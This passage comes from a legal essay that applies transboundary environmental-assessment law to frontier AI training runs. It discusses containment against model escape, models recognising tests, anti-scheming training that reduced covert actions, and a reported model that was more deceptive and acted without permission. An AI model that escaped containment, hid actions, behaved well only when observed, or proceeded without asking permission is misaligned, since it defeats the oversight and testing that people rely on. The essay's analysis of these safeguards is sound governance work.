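OpenAI's November document describes several measures to keep models from escaping. Sandboxes, which are closed computing environments, restrict what a model can do. Virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out so that engineers can find weaknesses. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as producing training data for another model or scoring its answers.

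An assessment should also state how far these measures depend on each other. If three measures each fail one time in ten, independently, all three fail together one time in 1,000. If one flaw disables two of them, the figure is closer to one in 100. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face attack that sandboxing alone was not enough.

Most of these measures do little against customers who misuse the finished model or a thief who copies the weights. Those dangers require refusals, checks on customers, limits on who can copy files, and a way to withdraw the model. A safety case comes closest to what Appendix II requires here, because its writers must argue that the measures are sufficient, whereas a system card might just list them.

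### Forecasting a model that does not exist

Appendix II requires an explicit account of the predictive methods, the assumptions and the data. For a mill, that means a computer model of the river and measurements of its flow, which Botnia's engineers could take before construction began. The hardest part of assessing a training run is that the company has to predict what an AI model can do before the model exists.

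Perplexity is the easiest result to predict. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how researchers used small models, trained with up to 10,000 times less computation, to forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text in the company's own code. Suppose the company in the example run does the same. Its previous model had an average −ln *p* of 1.60, and the company estimates from the small models that ten times as much computation will reduce this to 1.51. Perplexity would then fall from 4.95 to about 4.53.

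Even an accurate forecast of perplexity could miss a sudden jump in hacking ability. Suppose an attack on a hospital takes 50 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time completes about 0.5 per cent of its attacks (0.9^50). At 97 per cent per step, it completes about 22 per cent. Real attackers can retry a failed step, so the example exaggerates the effect, but it shows how steady progress on small tasks can produce a sudden change on a long one.

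Results from 2026 also support this. In the Linux test described earlier, GPT-6 Cyber built working attacks for nearly six times as many flaws as GPT-5.6 Sol. An official who had expected the number to double would have forecast about a third of the actual figure. GPT-6 Cyber was a specialised product, so the increase probably came from post-training as well as computation. That makes forecasting before day 0 harder still, because the company may not have settled its post-training plans by then.

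Good behaviour is no easier to forecast, because a newer model can behave worse than the one before it. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a newsletter post by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and would press on with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI cancelled the model's release.

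The assessment should therefore give an estimated range for each dangerous skill, say what evidence would raise or lower the estimate, and set dates for testing checkpoints. Tests of the simpler skills that a dangerous one depends on, such as finding a flaw or moving from one computer to another, can give earlier warning than tests of a whole attack.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Testing a checkpoint reduces the uncertainty, but a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92.

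A model's test results can change when it recognises that it is being tested, as Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. They also found evidence that the model's awareness of being tested was lowering the rate, so part of the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

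The size of the error depends on how often the model recognises a test. Suppose it recognises 80 per cent of them and always behaves well when it does. The covert actions that testers observe in 0.4 per cent of tests then all come from the remaining fifth, and the rate in real use is 0.4 ÷ 0.2, or 2 per cent. In a million sessions that means 20,000 covert actions instead of 4,000. An assessment that reports only the 0.4 per cent leaves out the assumption that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

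Tests can also be too short. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that the pre-deployment tests had not caught, and the company paused access. OpenAI concluded that a test should match the kind and length of work the model will do in real use, and it turned the failures into new tests. This was sensible, but OpenAI could do it only after the failures had happened. In the example run, this would mean discovering such failures after day 60, when staff would already be using the checkpoint.

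### Gaps in knowledge and monitoring

Under Appendix II, a study should list the gaps in its writers' knowledge. In Pulp Mills, the list would have included how the river's reversals affected the effluent. For a training run, it would include the effect of post-training, the share of tests that the model recognises as tests, and skills for which no test yet exists. For each gap, the company should say when it expects to know more and what it will refrain from doing until then.

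Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that officials complied with formal procedures while practising "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. An assessment can go wrong in the same way if the people writing it fill in every heading but leave out doubts that would delay the project. A requirement to list gaps helps only if someone else can add to the list.

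Monitoring should check the forecasts against what happens. Just as a mill's operator samples the river after the plant opens, an AI company can test checkpoints and record what its models do. Before the run starts, the assessment needs to list only the dates, the tests and the results that would stop the run. Company safety policies already schedule tests of this kind and are the closest existing equivalent to such a plan.

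### Safety cases before training, and who reviews them

OpenAI called in September 2026 for safety documentation before frontier reinforcement learning runs, and earlier proposals had also covered training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) includes training and fine-tuning among the activities whose safety a developer should be able to justify. Anthropic wrote that year that a full safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages and should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a system. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

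According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the proposal by 卜, the review documents would cover containment, live monitoring and the training that shapes the model's behaviour. Teams would also track whether the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour. A person from another team would then write a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and giving an independent estimate of the risk. The training team would have to reply.

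The case would then go to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom could veto the run. Internal oversight bodies could read the documents, and auditors would have enough access to verify them. The company would have a plan to pause every affected run if a new problem undermined the case.

The dissent report is the best part of the proposal and comes closer than any published document to Appendix II's item on gaps in knowledge. The individual vetoes are also valuable because a majority cannot outvote the head of safety. By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release. It was less definite about who would conduct the review, saying that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its determinations and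 that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

The people with a veto would still work for the company whose run they were reviewing. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, report that months before OpenAI's newest models attacked outside organisations, two employees told top executives that the company was not monitoring the models properly during testing. The executives ignored them. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in October 2026 that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough". He blamed the companies' culture, which new documentation would not necessarily change. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

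Outside reviewers have begun to get limited access. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic agreed to give staff from METR "employee-like access" to its systems but advised employees not to share its models' architectures, or internal designs. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Architectures matter to a safety review because a new design can make a model harder to monitor. Three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 said they had raised that concern inside the company. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, and that in October it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors.

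The parties in Pulp Mills had a similar argument about independence. Uruguay wanted the judges to be cautious with reports by the parties' hired experts and to give special weight to the International Finance Corporation's reports. Argentina thought that a report's care and completeness mattered as well as its author's independence. The Court declined to rank the reports in general and weighed the evidence itself. Neither a respected outside group's signature nor the company's authorship would by itself decide whether State A could rely on a safety case.

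If State A's officials can read the safety case and the dissent report, they have a good start on the items about mitigation, methods and gaps. They would need to add what OpenAI's proposal leaves out. The proposal applies to reinforcement learning, so in the example run it might require nothing before day 120. It also does not ask for alternatives to the run or an account of who in other countries might be hurt.

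### A one-page assessment of the example run

The last item in Appendix II is a non-technical summary. For a mill, it would include a map of the river and the discharge point. The table below summarizes State A's whole assessment of the example run in about a page. A dagger (†) marks each invented number.

| Item | State A's entry |
|---|---|
| Activity and purpose | Pre-training of a model with 2 trillion† parameters in State A, using 1.04 × 10^27† operations on 100,000† accelerators for 120† days. Staff use from day 60†, post-training in State B from day 120†, release about day 300†. Customers will use it for programming and office work. The company will not publish the weights. |
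| Alternatives | No run: customers keep the previous model, trained with 10^26† operations. Smaller run of 3 × 10^26† operations: rejected, because a checkpoint on day 35† will give similar evidence. Training without internet access: adopted. Delay of 6† weeks to complete the isolation: adopted. Removing papers on dangerous pathogens: adopted. |
| Surroundings | About 3,000† hospitals and water utilities in 40† countries, with outdated software that attackers can reach over the internet. |
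| Impact and significance | Theft before release: 2%† chance. Escape causing physical damage abroad: 0.3%† chance. Misuse: 6† more successful attacks on hospitals a year, with a range of 0 to 40†. The misuse is significant. |
| Mitigation | Isolated servers, approval by 2† people before anyone copies the weights, checks on customers, refusals, and a procedure for withdrawing the model within 1† hour. |
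| Methods, assumptions and data | Extrapolation from 8† small models and the previous model, and simulated attacks with refusals switched off. The escape estimate assumes that the barriers fail independently. |
| Gaps in knowledge | The effect of post-training, the share of tests that the model recognises, and the number of criminal groups that would use it. |
| Monitoring | Tests on days 35†, 60† and 120† and before release. Staff may not use the checkpoint if it completes more than 5%† of the simulated attacks. |
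| Plain summary | The finished model could help criminals shut down hospitals in other countries. The planned precautions reduce this danger but do not remove it. |

The range for misuse comes from the earlier calculation with 200 criminal groups. The model adds no attacks if the success rate stays at 2 per cent, six if it rises to 5 per cent and 40 if it reaches 22 per cent. An affected state might know its own hospitals well enough to correct the starting rate of 2 per cent. It could not do so if State A had told it only that the model was rated High. On the narrow reading, which counts only physical consequences, the assessment would exclude the misuse estimate, and State A's conclusion would rest on the 0.3 per cent chance of escape.

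## Counting the combined risk of many runs and many developers

State A's one-page assessment gave the example run a 0.3 per cent chance of an escape that causes physical damage abroad. An official could reasonably approve the run based on that figure. But if officials in several countries approve fifty similar runs based on similar figures, nobody has asked whether the combined risk is acceptable.

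Rivers present the same problem. Costa Rica's road supplied at most 2 per cent of the San Juan's sediment. Ten such roads might add 20 per cent, yet a government that studied them one at a time could conclude each time that the effect was small. A cumulative assessment avoids this by counting an activity's effects together with those of other past, present and planned activities.

Paragraph 104 of the 2015 judgment does not mention cumulative effects. Two international courts have since addressed them in advisory opinions on climate change. Advisory opinions answer legal questions from international bodies and do not bind states, but governments and judges give them considerable weight.

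### The law of the sea tribunal's opinion of 2024

Mayer (2025), in *Request for an Advisory Opinion Submitted by the Commission of Small Island States*, writes that Tuvalu and Antigua and Barbuda created an organisation of small island states in 2021 whose main function was to request an advisory opinion. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS, 2024) replied in May 2024 that greenhouse gas emissions are a form of marine pollution because they put carbon dioxide and heat into the sea.

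That finding made Article 206 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea applicable. When a state has "reasonable grounds for believing" that planned activities may cause substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes to the marine environment, it must assess them "as far as practicable" and report the results.

In paragraph 365, ITLOS said that the broad wording of Article 206 "does not preclude" an assessment from covering "the cumulative impacts of these and other activities on the environment". It explained that emitting activities that are insignificant in isolation may still "produce significant effects if evaluated in interaction with other activities". This paragraph allows a state to count combined effects but does not clearly oblige it to. In paragraph 367, the tribunal went further and concluded that any planned activity that may cause such harm through emissions, "including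 cumulative effects, shall be subjected to an environmental impact assessment".

The better reading of the two paragraphs is that a state must examine combined effects in its assessment, with some freedom over how. A government could try to reconcile them differently, by arguing that combined effects help decide whether it must make an assessment, but that it may choose whether to study them in the assessment itself. That would be odd, because a state could owe an assessment because of the combined effects and then leave them out. However, the tribunal was interpreting a treaty. It noted that the basic duty to assess is also customary law, but did not say the same of the part on combined effects.

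### The International Court of Justice's opinion of 2025

In July 2025, the International Court of Justice answered broader questions about climate change from the UN General Assembly. It found in paragraph 134 of its opinion that the customary duty of prevention covers cumulative, global processes as well as the direct cross-border harm in its earlier cases. Some governments had argued that the duty covers only direct harm, but the Court disagreed because it had said in 1996 that the duty also protects areas beyond any state's control.

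In paragraph 276, the International Court of Justice said that a risk of significant harm may arise from "the cumulative effect of different acts undertaken by various States and by private actors", even if it is hard to identify each state's share. It said states "must assess the possible cumulative effects" of their own activities and of those that others plan within their jurisdiction, and then quoted the tribunal's remark about activities that are insignificant in isolation. The tribunal had said that Article 206 "does not preclude" assessing cumulative effects, whereas the Court required states to do so, under custom as well as a treaty.

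Bankes explains in *What Are the Implications of the International Court's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* that a state can owe the duty of prevention even if its own emissions could never cause significant harm by themselves. This is a useful answer to a government that says its companies' training runs are only a few among many.

The Court said in paragraph 298 that it may be reasonable for states to examine emissions through "general procedures covering different forms of activities". It still wanted separate impact assessments for "particularly significant proposed individual activities", which might cover, for example, an activity's downstream effects. Judges Dalveer Bhandari and Sarah Cleveland took this to mean that a government deciding whether to license fossil fuel production has to consider the burning of the fuel. Foster's *Stringent due diligence under customary international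 law* quotes their reason: "Fossil fuels are produced in order to be burned".

A neighbour worried about customers misusing a model could similarly argue that companies train models to sell their use. State A would reply that burning is the normal use of oil, whereas an attack on a hospital is a crime that the company forbids. This reply has some force, but State A could no longer claim that everything customers do later falls outside an assessment.

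In paragraph 299, the International Court of Justice said that due diligence "sometimes also implies" duties to notify and consult, and repeated the conditions from paragraph 104 of its 2015 judgment. For climate change, it added that notification and consultation are particularly warranted "when an activity significantly affects collective efforts" to deal with the harm. It gave the example of a change of policy on exploiting resources linked to emissions. It also mentioned information that states need to cooperate.

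By analogy, State A might have to notify other states before repealing its rules on testing models, even if no particular run required notification. But this duty would depend on there being a collective effort that the repeal could affect. Climate treaties provide one for emissions, while governments have mostly made voluntary promises about frontier AI.

The 2025 opinion has two other limits as a precedent for AI. The Court extended the duty to global harm with many causes, but only if the harm is environmental, so the dispute over hospitals and power grids remains. It also described the standard of due diligence for the climate as "stringent", partly because scientists have "indisputably established" the character of the risk, which they have not done for AI training.

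### Mayer's criticism and the replies

Benoit Mayer, a climate law scholar at the University of Reading, doubted the value of these proceedings before either court had answered. In *International Advisory Proceedings on Climate Change* (2023), he predicted that judges would struggle to determine what the law requires on sharing the burden of reducing emissions.

He thinks the outcome largely confirmed this. In *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation*, Mayer (2026) notes that the Court wanted compliance with the duty of prevention to be "determined objectively" but did not clearly indicate a concrete method. He is harsher in *Advisory proceedings on climate change* (2026), where he writes that the climate opinions "struggle to reach findings that are neither obvious nor dubious" and give no clear benchmarks for what a particular state must do. He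 blames the questions, which required more than the courts could deliver.

Paragraph 276 is open to the same criticism. The Court told states to assess cumulative effects but did not say how many years ahead to look, whose plans to include, or when a combined risk becomes significant.

To make the opinion workable, Mayer proposes that a court look for signs that a state is making a proper effort, such as long-term targets, consistent policies and a requirement to assess projects. If the state repeatedly failed to take such steps, the court would presume a breach unless the state could show otherwise. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar approach in 2024, when it relied on several "critical lacunae", or gaps, in Switzerland's climate policy. In his note on the tribunal's opinion, Mayer points out that most states already use impact assessments to limit emissions, and calls this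 "plainly insufficient" by itself.

Other scholars are more positive. An essay on Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, welcomes the Court's clarification that states which reject the climate treaties still have obligations under custom. Papadaki's *In a general manner* defends the kind of generality Mayer criticises, though it does not name him. She argues that broad statements support the development of later law, and that the opinion has already clarified who may sue. She also shows that the International Law Commission is using the opinion in its new work on due diligence. The special rapporteur for that work believes the two courts have clarified which factors matter, but Papadaki concedes that his or her report probably does not yet identify them clearly.

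These positions are compatible, because an opinion can be useful to the Commission's lawyers and still give a judge little to apply. But Mayer's criticism is stronger for AI than for climate change. The International Court of Justice could say in paragraph 314 that full compliance with the climate treaties "suggests" substantial compliance with custom, but no treaty sets an equivalent of the temperature goal for AI. His indicia would therefore be particularly helpful for AI. A judge could not say how much AI risk the world should accept, but could check whether State A had ever listed the runs on its territory or asked whether they shared a weakness.

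### How far AI risk resembles emissions

The climate opinions apply directly to a data centre's emissions. Fifty runs like the example run, all on gas power, would release about 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 0.02 per cent of the nearly 40 billion tonnes the world releases from fossil fuels each year. State A should include the runs' emissions in its climate accounts, but they have little to do with what the models can do.

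A tonne of carbon dioxide has much the same effect on the climate whoever releases it, so governments can measure emissions and add them up. The risks of training runs have no common unit. Fifty models that translate documents might together be much less dangerous than one model that can design a pathogen. If nearly all the danger comes from a single run, assessing that run well will identify most of it, and counting the others will add very little.

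Competition is a better reason for cumulative assessment. ITLOS quoted the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which calls climate change a collective action problem. Every emitter affects the others, and reducing emissions fails if each acts only in its own interest. AI developers are in a similar position, since the company that releases first gains the customers while people everywhere bear the risk. OpenAI, for example, complained that its pause put it at a disadvantage. Competition can also increase the risk of each run, because a company may cut its safety tests from three months to one in response to a rival's release date. Emissions have no close equivalent, since one country's tonne of carbon dioxide does not make another country's tonne much more harmful.

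A company may also train a new model on an older model's answers, or use the older model to score the new one's work, so a fault in the older model can reach several successors. Separate models can be more dangerous in combination. Suppose one company publishes a model that is good at finding flaws in software but cannot exploit them, and another publishes a model that can write attacks once someone describes the flaw. Each company's assessment might correctly report a limited danger, even though a criminal could use the two models together. This is close to the tribunal's phrase about evaluating activities "in interaction".

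Interaction between models can also reduce risk. If hospitals use one model to find and repair flaws in their software, a later model will have fewer to exploit. A fair cumulative assessment would include this reduction.

### Ten runs and fifty runs

If each run has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing serious cross-border harm, and the runs are independent (the outcome of one does not affect the chances in another), then each has a 0.999 chance of causing no such harm. The chance that at least one of *n* runs causes such harm is therefore 1 − 0.999^*n*. This is about 1 per cent for ten runs and about 4.9 per cent for fifty.

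The risks of different runs are probably not independent. Developers may use the same chips, the same software for isolating models and similar training methods, so one flaw could affect many runs at once. Competition could also raise the risk of every run. The 0.1 per cent figure is a guess, and if it is too low for one run, it is probably too low for the others. The table shows how the results change under invented assumptions.

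| Assumption | Chance of serious harm from at least one of ten runs | From at least one of fifty runs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs, 0.1% each | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| Half of each run's 0.1% comes from one flaw that all runs share | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Competition triples each run's risk to 0.3% | 3.0% | 13.9% |
| A one in ten chance that the true risk is 1% per run, and otherwise none | 1.0% | 3.9% |

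The shared flaw makes the combined risk look misleadingly low, because accidents that come in clusters lower the chance of at least one. But if the flaw does cause harm, it does so in all fifty runs, and the affected states have to deal with fifty emergencies at once. An assessment should therefore report how many incidents could happen together as well as the chance of at least one.

The last row is relevant to the common argument that we can relax because companies have trained many models without a disaster. If officials initially see a 10 per cent chance that each run carries a 1 per cent risk, fifty safe runs should lower that chance only to about 6 per cent.

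Risk may also grow with each generation of models. If it doubles each time, from 0.1 per cent for the first model to 1.6 per cent for the fifth, the chance of serious harm from at least one of the five is about 3.1 per cent, and the last model accounts for roughly half of it. In that case officials should concentrate on the newest run.

The independent case also helps answer the objection that competitors would train a dangerous model anyway. Suppose the fifty runs are spread evenly across five states. The forty runs outside State A give a combined risk of about 3.9 per cent, and State A's ten raise it to 4.9 per cent. That increase of about one percentage point is almost exactly what State A's runs would contribute if nobody else were training models. Its contribution would be much smaller only if foreign companies would train extra models to replace the ones it stopped. State A would need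 evidence of such replacement, because the existence of competitors does not prove it.

### Assessing a national programme

State A could assess its whole national programme instead of asking every company to estimate everyone else's risk. Environmental lawyers call a study of a plan or policy covering many projects a strategic assessment. A 2003 protocol to the Espoo Convention requires these assessments for certain plans and programmes in fields such as energy and transport, but it binds only its parties and does not mention AI training.

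Foster thinks the Court may have meant something like this by "general procedures" in paragraph 298. She calls the passage "open to interpretation". It might cover a single national decision, such as reopening bids for oil and gas exploration, or a strategic study of a much wider range of activities. Either way, the Court said only that such procedures may be reasonable, so a state could also comply by properly studying combined effects in each individual assessment.

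For AI, the programme-wide study can find problems that no company could find alone. Suppose five companies in State A each plan two frontier runs over the next two years. They cannot easily show each other their schedules and safety measures without giving away secrets, and doing so might break competition law. A government office can collect the plans in confidence and check how many of the ten runs rely on the same isolation software, how many use answers from the same older model, and whether overlapping release dates are likely to shorten testing. The study should also cover the government's own part in the programme, such as subsidies, cheap electricity and models for military use.

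The office can then recommend measures that affect every run. If State A requires the same minimum testing period of every company, none can gain an advantage by testing for less time. On the invented figures in the table, preventing competition from tripling the risk would lower the total for ten runs from 3.0 to 1.0 per cent. State A could also require a company that finds a security flaw in shared isolation software to tell the other four within a day. A company assessing only its own run would have no reason to propose either rule.

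The example run would still need its own assessment, because it fits the Court's description of a particularly significant individual activity and because officials cannot use a national summary to judge how well the company protects against theft. The translation model could rely on the national study unless its tests produced unexpected results.

A programme-wide study would go out of date quickly, so State A should revise it whenever a company adds a large run. A government that is paying for the programme may be reluctant to find it dangerous, so it would need reviewers from outside the responsible ministry. State A can demand plans only from companies within its jurisdiction, which account for ten of the fifty runs in the invented case above.

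For the other forty, State A depends on other governments. In paragraph 304 the International Court of Justice said that states must make good-faith efforts to reach "appropriate forms" of collective action on climate change, though they need not conclude a treaty. It added in the next paragraph that they must cooperate on emission targets or on a method for working out each state's contribution. States have no agreed way to measure a contribution to AI risk, so a similar duty for AI would have to begin with something simpler, such as exchanging the number, size and dates of planned runs and any flaws found in software that several developers use. None of this would reveal how a model works. If a rival refused, State A could estimate the rival's runs from public information about chips and power supplies, and give the estimate as a range.

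## Which states count as potentially affected

When an assessment confirms a risk, State A must notify "the potentially affected State", in the words of the 2015 judgment. The singular suited a dispute between two countries about one river. But the finished model in the example run could help criminals attack hospitals in about 40 countries, and an escaped model could damage computers almost anywhere. State A therefore has to decide which governments to notify, and existing law offers only partial guidance.

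### How governments choose now

In its river cases, the International Court of Justice identified the affected state by its location and by the river that would carry the harm. The International Law Commission's 2001 Articles use a more general definition, under which a state is likely to be affected if there is a risk of significant harm in its territory or in another place under its control. Applying that definition requires identifying in advance where the harm would occur.

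Under the Espoo Convention, if a listed project is likely to have a significant adverse impact across a border, the state of origin must notify every party it thinks may be affected. A government that wants to avoid a dispute may notify too few states, so Article 3(7) lets a state that was left out demand information and a discussion. If the two states still disagree about whether such an impact is likely, either can put the question to an inquiry commission of scientific experts.

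Romania was the first to use this procedure, in 2004, over Ukraine's Bystroe Canal in the Danube delta. The commission concluded in 2006 that significant harm to Romania was likely. According to UNECE's *Report of the Implementation Committee on its fifty-seventh session* (2023), Ukraine was still in breach of the convention over the canal, although it had signed an agreement with Romania in 2022. The inquiry settled who was affected, but it took far longer than the 300 days between the start of the example run and the model's release.

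Article 11 of the Commission's Articles contains a similar right. A state with reasonable grounds to think itself at risk may ask for notification and must explain its reasons in writing. If the state of origin refuses, it must give documented reasons, and the two must consult if the first state is still not satisfied. British planning rules go a little further for states in the European Economic Area. The Planning Inspectorate's *Nationally Significant Infrastructure Projects* explains that the notification procedure applies if either the British government or the state itself thinks that state is likely to be significantly affected.

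### Hinkley Point C and unlikely accidents

Hinkley Point C is a two-reactor nuclear power station on the Bristol Channel in England, about 150 miles from the Irish coast, according to Energy Voice. The British government approved it on 19 March 2013 without notifying other parties to the Espoo Convention, because it thought significant harm abroad was unlikely. Nobody claimed that a severe accident was probable, so the dispute was about whether a state must notify others of a project that could cause a disastrous accident but almost certainly never will.

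An Taisce, an Irish conservation charity, challenged the approval in the English courts. It relied on guidance described in Local Government Lawyer's *An Taisce loses challenge to Hinkley Point C consent*. The convention's Implementation Committee, which reviews whether parties comply, had suggested consulting even where the likelihood of an effect was low. European Union guidance recommended consulting unless an effect "can be excluded with certainty". The courts sided with the government, taking "likely" to mean a real risk and treating a severe accident as too remote to qualify.

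Austria, roughly 1,000 km away, took part in the assessment anyway, citing the convention. Its experts argued in Environment Agency Austria's *Hinkley Point C* (2013) that calculated probabilities of rare accidents are only indicative. If that is right, a very small calculated probability is not a safe reason for a government to leave another country off the list.

The Implementation Committee found in 2016 that the United Kingdom had not complied with the convention. According to Parallel Parliament's *Hinkley Point C Power Station* (2016), the British minister Andrea Leadsom told Parliament that the parties still had to approve the committee's recommendations. The committee also asked for construction to stop until it was clear whether notification would be useful, BloombergNEF reported, but construction continued. According to Oireachtas (2018), a record of the Irish parliament, the United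 Kingdom wrote to Ireland in December 2016, again denying any duty to consult but asking whether notification would still be useful.

The parties met in Minsk in June 2017 and took no decision on the case. According to EUobserver's *Nuclear accountability curbed by EU politics and industry interests* (2017), this left no precedent for other countries to follow. That month a different committee, which oversees the Aarhus Convention on public participation, also found against the United Kingdom. The committee said that authorities must consider how large the effects of a nuclear accident would be "even if the risk of an accident is very small", as quoted in the Consultation Institute's *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention*.

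The British government changed its practice without changing its legal position. In BEIS's *Espoo Implementation Committee Recommendations* (2017), a letter from the energy ministry to Germany, it denied any breach but offered up-to-date environmental information and allowed 12 weeks for comments. It went further with a second nuclear station, Sizewell C. The Planning Inspectorate's *Notification in relation to the Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment* (2019) told recipients that the government, "mindful of the findings" on Hinkley Point C, had decided to notify them whether or not it considered significant effects likely. World Nuclear News' *UK sees no transboundary issues with Sizewell C* reports that the government chose to inform every signatory state.

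The government's own screening of Sizewell C had produced a much shorter list. The Planning Inspectorate's *Regulation 32 Transboundary Screening* first identified only the Netherlands for notification, and two later rounds identified no countries. The number of countries to notify about the power station therefore ranged from zero to more than forty, depending on the test.

These events are mixed evidence of what custom requires. The Espoo and Aarhus committees were interpreting treaties, and the parties to the Espoo Convention did not endorse the finding on Hinkley Point C. A government that sends notices while denying that it has to is not accepting a legal duty. But the Espoo committee's approach has more support than its Hinkley finding. In 2023 the committee repeated an earlier opinion, annexed to a decision of the parties, that notification is necessary unless a significant impact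 "can be excluded". It applied this to a planned tourist complex in Ukraine, 78 km from the nearest border, because of the project's scale and a river linking it to Hungary and Romania. The Commission's definition of risk, which includes a low probability of disastrous harm, also fits the committee's view better than it fits Britain's. A government in State A that put the probability of a model causing a disaster at one in 1,000 would have a poor case for notifying no other state.

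### Notifying the states that host the computing

For AI, the easiest rule to apply is to notify the states where the chips are. In the example run that means State B, which hosts post-training. If the company later serves customers from data centres in six more countries, the rule adds those six.

State B has good reason to want a notice, because thieves could copy the weights from its data centre, and a model that escaped during post-training would first reach the systems connected to it. State B also has duties of its own and can inspect the site. The rule is mainly useful for finding governments that can help control the risk. It is poor at finding the people who bear that risk, because companies put data centres where power and land are available, while criminals would use the model against hospitals with old software, wherever they are. Under this rule, State A would notify only State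 B before the example run, whether or not State B is one of the 40 countries in its assessment.

### Notifying states with a particular exposure

State A could instead notify the countries that the model is especially likely to harm. This option is closest to the reasoning in the river cases, with weak defences in place of a downstream position. In its assessment, State A estimated six extra attacks a year, and at most 40, on 3,000 vulnerable facilities in 40 countries. If the attacks fall on these facilities at random, a country's expected share of the attacks equals its share of the facilities. The chance that it suffers at least one attack in a year is 1 − *e*^(−*x*), where *x* is the number of attacks it can expect that year. All the figures in this table are invented.

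| Vulnerable facilities in the country | Extra attacks expected per year | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least one if the model adds 40 attacks in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.6 | 45% | 98% |
| 75 (the average) | 0.15 | 14% | 63% |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.6% | 3.9% |

The first two countries face a real risk under the English courts' reading of "likely", and the third arguably doesn't. State A would have to notify all three under the Espoo committee's test, because it cannot exclude an attack in any of them. Whether it must notify the third country therefore depends more on the choice of test than on the precision of the estimates.

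States can be exposed in ways other than having weak defences. A country might run its power grid on the same software as State A, so that an attack developed against one would work against the other. Another might use the model heavily in its public services, and State A's precautions could then harm it. According to the assessment, the company can withdraw the model within an hour. That would be a good way to stop an attack, but it would disrupt, without warning, a tax office or an ambulance service that depends on the model.

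The rule has two practical drawbacks. A published list of exposed countries would show criminals where to attack, so State A would have to write to those governments privately. The list also depends on the scenarios officials thought of. It would help little against a pathogen designed with the model's help, since an outbreak can start in one country and spread to the others.

### Notifying all states through a common body

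State A could avoid choosing which states to notify by sending a notice to an international body, which would pass it to every government. If companies around the world began fifty frontier runs in a year, notifying the other 192 members of the United Nations separately about each run would take 9,600 letters. Using a common body would reduce this to fifty notices, about one a week, which even a small foreign ministry could read.

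For the example run, this rule would cover the country with three vulnerable facilities and all the countries that State A's scan missed. It suits the escape scenario best, because officials cannot predict where a model acting on its own would go. But State A would have to assume that anything it sent to 193 governments would reach its rivals and soon the press, so it could not include much. Governments have also not yet assigned any international body to receive such notices.

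### Notifying states that ask

The remaining possibility is to let states identify themselves as potentially affected. This rule has the best support in existing texts, from Article 3(7) of the Espoo Convention and Article 11 of the 2001 Articles. It also brings in information that State A does not have, such as a health ministry's knowledge of which of its hospitals have not updated their software in ten years.

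A state far from a project can also ask to take part in its assessment. In 2010 Micronesia, in the Pacific, asked to take part in the Czech assessment of plans to refurbish the Prunéřov coal-fired power station, because the plant's emissions would add to the warming that threatens Micronesia's islands. Micronesia could not have been a party to the Espoo Convention then, since it was open only to countries in the UN's European region, which includes North America. The Czech government later approved the project, but Micronesia had at least made officials consider an effect on the other side of the world, which it could do because the plans were public.

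The main weakness of this rule is that training runs are usually secret. Without some earlier notice, most governments would learn of the example run at its release on about day 300, too late to influence pre-training. Rivals could also misuse the rule. State C, which is racing State A to build better models, might ask for the assessment to learn about the company's methods. It would have to explain its reasons in writing, but its hospitals could be at risk too, so its explanation might be sound. State A would do better to limit the technical detail it sends than to refuse a country because it is a competitor.

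### Assessments that already go to every state

Governments already circulate assessments widely where there is no single neighbouring state to notify. Under the 1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty, anyone planning an activity in Antarctica first considers how large its impact will be. If the impact is likely to be more than "minor or transitory", the responsible state must write a comprehensive evaluation, publish a draft and send it to every party. The parties have 90 days to comment, and an expert committee then advises the treaty's annual meeting. The state may not make a final decision until that meeting has had a chance to consider the draft, but this cannot delay the decision by more than 15 months. The final evaluation must address the comments.

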